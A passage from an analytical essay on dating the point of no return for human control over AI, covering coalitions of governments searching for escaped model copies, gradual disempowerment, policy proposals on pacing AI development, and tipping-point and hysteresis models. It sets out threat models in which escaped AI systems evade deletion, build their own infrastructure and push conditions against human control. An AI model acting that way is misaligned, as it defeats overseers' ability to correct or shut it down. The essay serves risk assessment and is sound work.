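The decision test requires a threshold of the same number of percentage points of influence for every actor. If each actor's threshold were instead a tenth of its own starting influence, a coalition that falls from 40 points to three would have passed its point of no return, but a member that falls from two points to one would not, even though it has less influence left.

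The argument also fails if joining the coalition stops members from acting alone. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rules that keep the parts of a system working towards the same goal also limit what each part can do. Suppose a treaty among the governments forbids any search until all members approve it, which takes 30 days. The group then has to start seeking approval by day 25. Without the treaty, the company's government could have waited until day 31 and still succeeded alone. A treaty that let members search at home while the others were deciding would avoid this problem.

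### What people could do together and what they will do

Humanity as a whole is the largest coalition, so its point of no return should come last. But it can act only if people coordinate. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Humanity has still acted together at times. When scientists found that certain industrial gases were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering.

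In the example, people who coordinated could start as late as day 79 and still delete every copy. Without coordination, the point of no return depends on who acts. It is day 7 if the company keeps quiet and nobody else finds out, and day 31 if the company reports the copies and its government responds.

Even governments that want to work together need time to agree. If that takes 60 days, they have to start talks by day 19. At that point the company's government could still delete every copy by itself, so it may see no need for talks. If it tries alone and fails by day 40, it is too late to negotiate a worldwide search.

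Governments may also have reasons not to take part. Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to shut down their data centres for a week. Each shutdown costs the country that makes it $5 billion and saves all ten countries $3 billion each in damage. Whatever the others do, a country that shuts down pays $5 billion to save itself $3 billion, so it is better off doing nothing. But if all ten act, each pays $5 billion and saves $30 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse by following their own interests than they would by cooperating. Axios uses the same term for AI companies that would like to slow down but are competing with one another.

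The two dates serve different purposes. Governments deciding whether to negotiate need to know what they could achieve together, or they may give up on a plan that would have worked. Someone estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe needs to know what people are likely to do. If a worldwide search would certainly succeed and nothing else would work, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that governments will agree to one, R(t) for humanity is 100 per cent and the forecast chance of recovery is 10 per cent. An assessor who publishes both figures shows how much an agreement would raise the chance of recovery.

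### When a lack of will counts

Some definitions are based on what people want instead of what they can do. One proposal separates a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic relationships depend on them too much. On this view, the soft point will probably come first and be about as difficult to reverse. In a small example of such attachment, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it.

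A critic of the proposal objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence is a strange basis for a point of *no* return. The proposal's defender replied that the soft point is reached only when AI has captured institutions so completely that nobody still has an independent will to govern.

Events in the United States in late 2026 support the critic. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings about AI were running into "political intransigence in Washington". After the November elections, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress had an appetite for heavy-handed AI regulation, though a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. An assessor who had declared a soft point of no return in September would have had to explain that change two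 months later.

But political will has to return before the options run out. Suppose an unwilling government has a 20 per cent chance each year of changing its mind. The chance that it does so in time is 67 per cent if it has five years, but about 2 per cent if it has only the 31 days in the example. Reluctance that would be a temporary obstacle in a slow loss of control is therefore close to permanent in a fast one.

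A lack of will counts toward an actor's point of no return only if it is someone else's and the actor can't change it in time. For the company on day 8, its government's refusal to search is as real an obstacle as a shortage of engineers. The government could reverse that refusal, so its own point of no return hasn't passed. Humanity as a whole includes everyone, so a lack of will affects how likely humanity is to recover, but not whether it still can.

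The exception is an actor that can no longer make its own decisions, like the officials who can't decide anything against an AI system's advice. The defender of the soft point described such an actor, and it fails the first of Chin and colleagues' requirements. An assessor who claims that a government has reached this stage needs better evidence than its current refusal to regulate AI. The assessor could show, for example, that every attempt to replace such officials has failed.

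### How law changes the list

People can also want to act but have no way to do it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development at some point, but argues that nobody yet knows how they would do it. Leicht warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms beforehand, policymakers will choose a flawed one.

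A law can supply such a mechanism. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposal is built on risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and assesses the main provisions.

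One provision would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for the power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. If deployment means release to customers, that power would not stop a system that escapes during training. A government with power over training could act before any copies of the system existed.

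The most useful provision in the example is a less dramatic one that would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. A company that would rather have kept quiet would have to reveal the escape, and the government could respond while it still had time. Disclosure wouldn't increase the number of deletions anyone could carry out, but it could move the point of no return, dated by what people will actually do, from day 7 to day 31.

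Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait, which a government agency could lengthen, would give people time to find a fault in a model before it helped build its successor. But the rule would bind only companies. Escaped copies of a model could start work on a successor at once, so the wait mainly gives people more options before an escape.

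Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland called the wait a good first step but recommended a longer wait.

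A company can wait without a law requiring it to, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says the gap highlights the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless".

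Chin and colleagues' distinction between what a system can do and what it will do applies here. Anthropic could still wait 90 days, though it has chosen 14. A law would change that choice by making competitors wait too.

Laws can also remove options. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI, a state government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would lose a power it might otherwise have had. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly supports this position. None of the November proposals is law yet, so the actions they describe are not available today. Lawmakers would first have to pass them, which would use up some of whatever time remains before the point of no return.

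Amodei and Lifland disagree most about which actor can do enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Whether a pause is feasible depends on who would have to pause. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. One company can therefore stop by itself, but getting every company in the world to stop is much harder.

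Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. If Lifland is right that an American slowdown alone isn't enough, the point of no return for the American government acting alone could come years before the one for the American and Chinese governments acting together.

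## Judging whether recoverability is lost at once or by degrees

The choice of threshold in the probability test hardly matters if people lose their chance of recovery within days, but it can move the date by more than a decade if they lose it over many years. Dating the point of no return therefore requires judging whether AI would cause a fast or a slow loss, and writers on existential risk have described both.

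### A decisive moment or a slow accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as a single event, "the decisive moment of human history", rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. On the matching view of AI, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The standard example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers to plan better, uses the better plans to take over factories and power stations, and becomes harder to stop at every step. Nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey eventually limits the growth of a predator population.

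Ord's description assumes that humanity fails at one decisive moment, which need not be dramatic. A slow enough loss may not have such a moment.

In Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause disruptions that society could survive one at a time, such as a flood of fake videos or a market crash set off by trading programs. The disruptions spread and make one another worse, and society becomes less able to repair the damage. Eventually, an event that society could once have absorbed triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

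The paper illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and people can hardly tell real recordings from fake ones. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and after years of disinformation people distrust one another too much to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

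Nobody can yet use this account to date the point of no return, because it depends on disruptions crossing critical thresholds whose values Kasirzadeh leaves to later work. Kasirzadeh suggests only what should inform those values, such as historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring.

The account also gives stronger support for a global collapse than for a permanent one. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But a collapse can reach every country and still be recoverable. In the imagined 2040, no superintelligent opponent is trying to stop people from rebuilding, so Rodriguez's fairly encouraging findings about survivors apply better here than they would after an AI takeover.

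Even if the collapse were permanent, a slow cause could still produce a sudden loss of recoverability. Suppose a great blackout is bound to happen eventually, with a 10 per cent chance each year. In 2030 society would have a 99 per cent chance of recovering from it. By 2040 AI has weakened society so much that this chance is only 40 per cent, but a two-year repair programme would restore it to 99 per cent. The best plan in 2040 is to start repairs at once. There is an 81 per cent chance that they will be finished before the blackout, so R(t) is 88 per cent (81 per cent of 99 plus 19 per cent of 40). If the blackout comes before repairs have started, R(t) drops to 40 per cent overnight. That is a fall of 48 percentage points, compared with 11 over the previous ten years.

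If the repairs took ten years instead of two, R(t) would already be down to 61 per cent in 2040, before any blackout. Most of the loss would then have been gradual. An assessor therefore needs to know both how long the damage took to build up and how long it would take to undo.

### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a trigger or a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments, despite their failures, broadly serve human interests. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. A company has to treat its staff well enough that they don't leave, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers will refuse.

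AI systems that can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers would remove these reasons. An institution could then neglect people without weakening itself. Competition would also push it to replace them, even if no AI system deceived anyone or sought power. In a scenario from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI become more successful, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the AI systems had the better strategy.

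Today people who lose influence in one part of society can often use another part to get it back. Workers whose employers ignore them can vote for stricter labour laws, and citizens whose government ignores them can turn to the press. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections between parts of society can also spread harm. Companies run by AI could use their wealth to influence governments, as rich companies have always done. Media companies could use AI to make content so addictive that it changes what people want, and therefore how they vote. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to protect them from these companies.

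Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares a government funded by AI taxes to one that is funded by oil and so has little reason to look after its people. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that people can live fairly well and still have little say in how their country is run. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while taxing the industry heavily. That supports the paper's advice to pass the AI tax before governments lose their reason to do so.

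The Saudi case resembles relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment. Suppose people control 90 per cent of the world's capital and AI systems 10 per cent, and that people's capital grows by 10 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 20 per cent. After about 25 years the AI systems control half of all capital, but people are 11 times as rich as when they started.

At that point people could probably still bring about a change of course, but few would demand one. By the time they were poor enough to demand it, they might no longer have the power to bring it about. Whether the loss is permanent depends largely on whether enough people object while they can still change the outcome.

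### The step that makes the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count influence as lost for good only if people permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Most of the argument for gradual disempowerment supports only the loss of influence. The argument that the loss would be permanent depends on the claim that people would lose their means of correcting institutions at the same time as the institutions stopped serving them. For example, people couldn't strike against a company that had no human workers, and a boycott would do little to a company that sold mainly to machines.

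*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way recoverability could be lost by degrees. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its staff become less able to exercise it. Eventually people lack the expertise and social standing to challenge what AI systems decide. They still vote and hold office, but they no longer hold power. According to the paper, the inability to challenge AI decisions is what makes the loss irreversible.

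Skills can come back, however, and how fast they do so matters. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability by assuming that people learn in proportion to what they can already do. If a profession could raise its skill by 10 per cent of its current level each year, it would take about six years to get from half its old level back to 90 per cent of it, but 47 years if it started from 1 per cent.

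The paper presents irreversibility as a mathematical result, not an assumption, but the result depends on that rule for learning. A profession that has kept good textbooks and recordings might relearn its work much faster. Existing evidence supports the model's figures for how quickly skills decay, but not its prediction of a critical threshold, which the paper calls a hypothesis. Researchers could test the prediction by taking AI away from people who have relied on it and measuring whether their skills return more slowly than they faded. The paper also recommends regular practice without AI, similar to fire drills, to keep skills from falling so low.

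Studies of how people use AI today can't settle whether the loss would be permanent either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot use for what it calls situational disempowerment, such as when an AI system distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person may recover from situational disempowerment by talking to a friend, but that is little evidence of whether a country could recover from structural loss.

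### Whether owners and voters could reverse course

The most detailed criticism of the argument, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, starts from the fact that people own things. If AI systems do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition among cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running a copy. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than half and give people the proceeds. In the example of the two growing shares of capital, taxing half of the AI systems' income would cut the growth of their capital to 10 per cent a year, and people would keep at least their 90 per cent share.

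Ownership can also let humans stop what an AI system is doing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, notes that a human owner who disliked what an AI system was doing with such a company could take out all its assets as dividends and close it. But the paper adds that if the company was doing well, an owner might rationally pay the AI systems a salary by letting them use some of its assets for their own goals. Owners who did this would profit while gradually handing over control.

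*How to Count AIs* expects people to deal with other kinds of disempowerment through politics, because they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This assumes the point in dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections, even if they continue, will still make governments serve the voters. A parliament could easily pass the 50 per cent tax while AI systems controlled a tenth of all capital. After 25 years, when they controlled half of all capital, whoever benefited from that half would oppose the tax, and parliament would be relying on advice and draft laws that AI systems had written.

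*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their power in this way, but not that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, it argues, and honest AI systems would warn them if they were about to lose control. A group that small should be able to agree on a way to prevent it. The essay therefore predicts that power would end up with a small human elite. It rates scenarios in which all humans lose power despite technically aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, and the essay is a set of rough notes from a couple of days' work.

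Defenders of the gradual argument answer with a hypothetical contest between two teams of people and AI systems, in which only the more powerful team survives the week. One team tells its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people no longer control it. The defenders add that even presidents and chief executives are less free than they seem, because they keep their jobs by serving the institutions they lead.

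Critics reply that companies and countries can usually survive coming second, and that people who want power for themselves won't set up an organisation that takes it away from them. The critics have the stronger argument, because the contest's result depends on the rule that the loser disappears. War between states sometimes comes close to that rule, but competition between companies rarely does when governments can regulate them.

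If a small elite kept control of the AI systems and everyone else lost it permanently, only the elite could still recover. An assessor would have to date the point of no return separately for the elite and for everyone else. The outcome could also be an existential catastrophe itself, since Ord counts a permanent global tyranny as one.

The criticism that matters most for R(t) comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that a sudden takeover may leave no chance to respond, whereas people will understand a gradual loss better as it unfolds and can use AI to help reverse it. If everyone were becoming poor and powerless, everyone would also have a strong reason to act. On this view, R(t) would stay high for years after the loss began.

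But the same essay makes the best case it can for the opposite view, and describes that case as more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies and several groups of countries compete. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who benefit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify doing so, while those who see the danger use AI less and fall behind. The extra time that a gradual loss provides then helps little, because fewer people want to use it each year.

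"Gradual" here means that recoverability is lost by degrees, which can still happen fast. If AI improves quickly enough, the whole process could take a few years or even months.

### When to report a date and when an interval

An invented case of sudden loss shows what difference the speed makes. Suppose people can shut down a group of hostile AI systems until the systems finish building their own power stations and data centres, which they will probably do around the start of 2036. If *t* is the number of years since the start of 2030, the chance of regaining control could be

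*R(t) = 90% ÷ (1 + e^((t − 6)/0.25))*

This curve stays close to 90 per cent for five years, drops to 45 per cent at the start of 2036 and is below 2 per cent a year later. The number 0.25 sets how fast it drops, and a smaller number would make the drop faster. The table compares this curve with the earlier example, in which the chance halves every two years.

| | Falls below 50% | Falls below 10% | Falls below 1% | From 50% to 1% |
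|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | December 2035 (5.9 years) | July 2036 (6.5 years) | February 2037 (7.1 years) | 14 months |
| Gradual loss | September 2031 (1.7 years) | May 2036 (6.3 years) | December 2042 (13.0 years) | 11 years and 3 months |

With a threshold of 10 per cent, the points of no return in the sudden and gradual cases are two months apart. Two assessors could both give the date as 2036 while describing very different dangers. If a government waited until the start of 2035, its chance of recovery would fall by two percentage points in the sudden case and by 74 in the gradual one.

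The two cases also call for different kinds of warning. In the sudden case, a yearly estimate of R(t) would show almost nothing wrong until the last year, so people would need to watch for the cause, such as the construction of the power stations. In the gradual case, the estimate would give the warning. Kasirzadeh likewise recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive risk. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

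A single date is informative only when the chance of recovery falls quickly, whatever the cause. If gradual disempowerment halved that chance every two months, it would fall from 50 to 1 per cent in about 11 months (5.6 halvings). That is less time than in the sudden case above, so a single date would serve quite well.

Whether recoverability falls quickly enough to give its loss a single date depends on the decision being made. A spread of 14 months hardly matters to a government deciding whether to start a ten-year programme of building shutdown switches, so "2036" is precise enough. But 14 months is far too long for a team responding to an escaped AI system to treat as one date.

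An assessor should also distinguish a slow loss from uncertainty about when a sudden one will come. Suppose the loss will be sudden but is equally likely to come at any time in the 12 years from the start of 2030. Averaged over the possible dates, the chance of recovery falls gradually and is 45 per cent at the start of 2036. The real chance at that moment would probably be close to either 90 per cent or zero. The assessor should therefore report that the drop will take about 14 months and could come at any time before 2042.

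For the gradual example, a report could read: "If people keep putting off action, their chance of regaining control will fall below 50 per cent in September 2031 and below 1 per cent in December 2042."

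## Using tipping points and hysteresis as models

A slow change in conditions can cause a sudden loss, and restoring the old conditions may not undo it. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied such losses for decades, and some writers on AI have borrowed their vocabulary. The terms are useful, but people often take them to mean that a loss is permanent when it isn't.

### A lake that turns murky and stays murky

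Many shallow lakes are naturally clear, with plants growing on the bottom. Pollution adds nutrients such as phosphorus, which feed algae. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the water often stays almost as clear until the nutrients pass a critical level, when it abruptly turns murky and most of the plants disappear. That critical level is a tipping point, a value of some condition beyond which a system moves by itself to a different state. Ecologists call the change a regime shift.

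Both states of the lake sustain themselves. The plants take up nutrients, hold the mud in place and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up the mud as they feed. Reducing pollution to its level just before the shift is therefore not enough to bring the plants back. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre. They returned in the 1990s, only after phosphorus had fallen below 0.10 milligrams per litre. This is hysteresis, in which undoing a change takes more than restoring the conditions under which it happened.

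Lake managers can also clear a lake more quickly by removing most of its fish for a while, and the water can stay clear permanently if the nutrient level isn't too high. Other ecosystems are harder to restore. The trees of a cloud forest collect water from passing clouds, so if people cut them down, the ground can become too dry for the forest to grow back.

### Losing control at one level and regaining it at another

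The standard equation for this behaviour is

*dx/dt = r + x − x³*

Let *x* be the degree of human control over AI systems and *r* the conditions that favour control, such as how many people can still do essential work without AI. (In the earlier safety-margin model, *r* worked against people.) The scale is arbitrary, but *x* is positive when people mostly direct the systems and negative when they mostly don't. The term *x* makes control self-reinforcing, because people who have control can use it to keep it. The term −*x*³ stops control from growing or shrinking without limit.

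Control is steady when *dx/dt* is zero, or *r* = *x*³ − *x*. The high-control state disappears where this curve turns, at *x* = 0.577 and *r* = −0.385. By symmetry, the low-control state disappears at *r* = +0.385. Between these two values of *r*, both states are possible, and which one the world is in depends on its history.

Suppose *r* falls slowly from 0.4 to −0.4 and then rises again.

| Conditions, *r* | Control while *r* is falling | Control while *r* is rising |
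|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

Control declines only slightly as *r* falls to −0.385, then collapses once *r* drops below that value. Raising *r* back to −0.3 or even to 0 doesn't restore it. Control returns only when *r* rises above 0.385.

Whether the loss is permanent depends on how far people can raise *r*. If they can raise it to 0.5, the collapse is damaging but recoverable. If they can raise it only to 0.2 and have no other way back, the loss is permanent. The hysteresis is the same in both cases, so it does not by itself make a loss irreversible. In terms of the feasibility test, the collapsed state lies inside the capture basin of high control in the first case and outside it in the second.

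Climate scientists often use "irreversible" in a weaker sense. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, apply it to systems that don't recover when conditions return to their original values. By that standard the change in Lake Veluwe was irreversible, although people reversed it. An assessor who reads that a social change would be "irreversible" should check which sense the writer means.

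People who can raise *r* only to 0.2 might still have two other ways back. They could push control up directly, as lake managers do by removing fish. At *r* = 0.2, control in the collapsed state is −0.88, and pushing it above −0.21 would let it rise to 1.09 by itself. A brief worldwide shutdown of AI systems might be such a push. People could also weaken the self-reinforcement, for example with rules that stop AI-run companies from using their wealth to gain political influence. If the *x* term in the equation were halved, control would return once *r* passed 0.136.

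The assessor has to judge what people could do after the collapse, when they might be much weaker. If people can raise *r* to 0.5 while they control governments and companies, but only to 0.2 once they have lost that control, the loss is permanent unless one of the other two ways works. Unlike a lake, hostile AI systems could also deliberately push *r* down as fast as people raised it.

### Speed, shocks and brief overshoots

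In the cases discussed so far, control collapses because conditions slowly pass a critical value. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from tipping caused by the speed of a change and tipping caused by random fluctuations.

*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) models plant-eating animals that thrive if the growth rate of their food plants rises slowly, but die out if it rises by the same amount too quickly. Rabbits, for instance, eat young plants but can't graze on ones that have grown too tall. The animals could have survived the new growth rate if they had had time to multiply first.

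Institutions may be in a similar position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that rapid change could temporarily increase the power of political elites, who could use it to capture institutions. So even if institutions fall behind AI only briefly, the effects could last.

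A simple model by Ashwin and colleagues shows how the speed of change alone can cause a collapse. A system follows a moving target, and the gap between them settles at the target's speed divided by the rate at which the system closes the gap. Suppose AI changes the rules that society needs by one unit a year, and lawmakers close the gap at a rate of 25 per cent a year. The gap settles at four units. If AI then changes the rules twice as fast, the gap grows towards eight. If institutions break down at a gap of six, they do so less than three years after the change speeds up, even though they could have adapted to the same AI systems if those had arrived more slowly.

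Slowing down again might not help. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found that reversing the trend sometimes comes too late to prevent tipping and sometimes causes it. By analogy, abruptly withdrawing AI from hospitals that depend on it could cause a breakdown that a phased withdrawal would avoid.

Random shocks can tip a system before conditions reach the critical value. In 1981 a hurricane badly damaged Caribbean coral reefs, but the coral began to grow back because sea urchins ate the competing algae. Then a disease killed most of the urchins. Fishing had already removed many of the algae-eating fish, so algae quickly overgrew the reefs. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis about AI, society likewise becomes fragile before an event causes its collapse.

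The equation shows how this fragility can build up while little seems to change. Each unit of time here is a year.

| Conditions, *r* | Degree of control | Sudden loss of control that would cause a collapse | Time to recover from half of a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 months |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 10 months |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 3 years and 8 months |

Control falls by 37 per cent as *r* drops from 0 to −0.38, but the largest shock that people can withstand shrinks by 89 per cent.

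A system can also pass its tipping point and recover. Ritchie and colleagues modelled the Atlantic Ocean circulation that helps to keep Europe warm, with an assumed tipping point of 4°C of global warming. In one run, warming exceeds that level by 1°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the circulation collapses. In another, warming exceeds it by 2°C but settles in 1,150 years, and the circulation weakens and then recovers because the overshoot is shorter.

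For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, the condition for avoiding collapse is approximately

*relative overshoot < 16 × (recovery time ÷ time above the tipping point)²*

The relative overshoot is the amount by which conditions exceed the tipping point, divided by the distance from the tipping point to the level where conditions finally settle. Doubling the time spent above the tipping point cuts the largest safe overshoot to a quarter. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the point of no return for a slow system lies beyond the tipping point. Their models are very simple, and they warn that links between systems could lower the thresholds.

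The equation for human control gives the same result. Suppose *r* drops overnight from 0 to −0.5. The world passes its tipping point that night, but control takes five years to fall from 1 to 0. If people restore *r* to 0 within those five years, control recovers by itself. If they can raise *r* to 0.3, they have about five and a half years. If they can raise it above 0.385 at any time, they never pass a point of no return. A deeper drop leaves less time. If *r* fell to −1 and people could restore it only to 0, they would have about 16 months.

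### Warning signals and their record

The last column of the table on fragility shows the best-known warning signal, critical slowing down. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares a system near its tipping point to a ball in a valley that is becoming flatter, so that the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. Researchers can look for this slowing in a series of measurements, which begin to swing more widely, with each one becoming more like the one before it.

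*The enrichment paradox*, the model of human skills discussed earlier, suggests watching for the same signals in skills that people have handed over to AI. A hospital could record how long its staff take to return to their normal pace after each failure of its AI system. If that time grew from an hour to a day over several years, the hospital would be losing its ability to manage without AI, even if its patients were doing as well as ever.

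These signals miss some collapses. Scheffer and colleagues say that ecosystems usually shift without much warning. A large enough shock can tip a system that shows no slowing. The method also assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, and Ashwin and colleagues point out that there is no general reason to expect this. The assumption may well be false for AI if new systems arrive every few months and institutions take years to adjust.

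Early warning signals also produce false alarms. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) cites both models of ecosystems that collapse without these signals and evidence that the signals can precede harmless changes. Even a fairly accurate signal can mislead when collapses are rare. Suppose that five institutions in a hundred are close to collapse, and that a signal flags four of them and 19 of the other 95. Only four of the 23 alarms, or 17 per cent, would be correct.

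### What the variables would be for AI and society

Some writers use the term "tipping point" without specifying any variables to measure. For example, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Krook argued in 2025 that human autonomy will decline slowly until a tipping point at which humanity loses control of society to AI systems.

A few recent models are more exact. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which they maintain by exploring and making mistakes. If AI gives them answers instead, they explore less. Above a tipping point of about 0.583 on a scale of AI use from 0 to 1, people can no longer sustain high ability. If they then stop using AI altogether, their ability recovers by itself only if it is still above about 5 per cent of the maximum. Below that, they need retraining or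 protected practice. The numbers are illustrative, and the result reverses if AI prompts people to explore more. In this model, people could pass the tipping point and still have plenty of ability left to recover.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the knowledge that a community shares. A programmer who solves a rare problem may explain the solution on a public forum, but one who gets the answer from an AI agent has nothing to post. In the model, shared knowledge eventually vanishes if AI advice is accurate enough and people respond by learning much less. This loss need not be permanent, because governments could ban AI agents for long enough to rebuild shared knowledge, then permanently limit the agents' accuracy, according to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper.

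*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls that remedy politically infeasible. It also objects that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their learning, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the last objection with a version in which AI generates some knowledge, so the collapse is not total. But knowledge from AI would preserve human control only if people could understand and use it.

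*The enrichment paradox* puts its threshold at the point where AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert human performance. GPT-4 had reached 86 per cent by March 2023 on the paper's measure, which relies on test scores and probably overstates AI's performance. If the threshold is real, AI has therefore already passed it, but in the model people can still reduce their loss of skill. With AI at 90 per cent, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without it nearly doubles the skill they keep.

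*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies the idea to contracts in which firms promise to keep staff who can override an AI system. Customers can't easily check that a firm is keeping this promise, so the firm has to back it by agreeing to pay several times the customer's loss if it doesn't. Courts may enforce such large payments only if they recognise a real interest in preserving human skills, and that interest exists only if the market already rewards such promises. In the model, withdrawing insurance for long enough destroys this arrangement, and restoring the insurance doesn't bring it back.

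Yet the trap is easy to escape, because lawyers can write the contracts differently. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, so the model describes what would follow if one did. Random changes could also undo the collapse, but the expected wait ranges from about 10⁴ to 10³⁵ periods, depending on the size of the changes.

Each of these models covers one ingredient of human control, such as skill, shared knowledge or contract law. None has a measured tipping point, and none describes people's control over AI as a whole. For *r*, an assessor might try the capacity to control AI minus the capability of AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss this gap, but they treat it as conceptual, and nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. There may also be no single *x*. Chin and colleagues argue that recovery requires systems that can absorb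 failures and rebuild at every level that matters, from a person's goals to a country's. The tipping point at which society loses control of AI is therefore still an analogy.

### Whether talk of tipping points helps

Even for the climate, where the physics is much better understood, some researchers want to use the term "tipping point" less. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that it covers too many different things. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-reinforcing, although many reviews list it as a tipping point.

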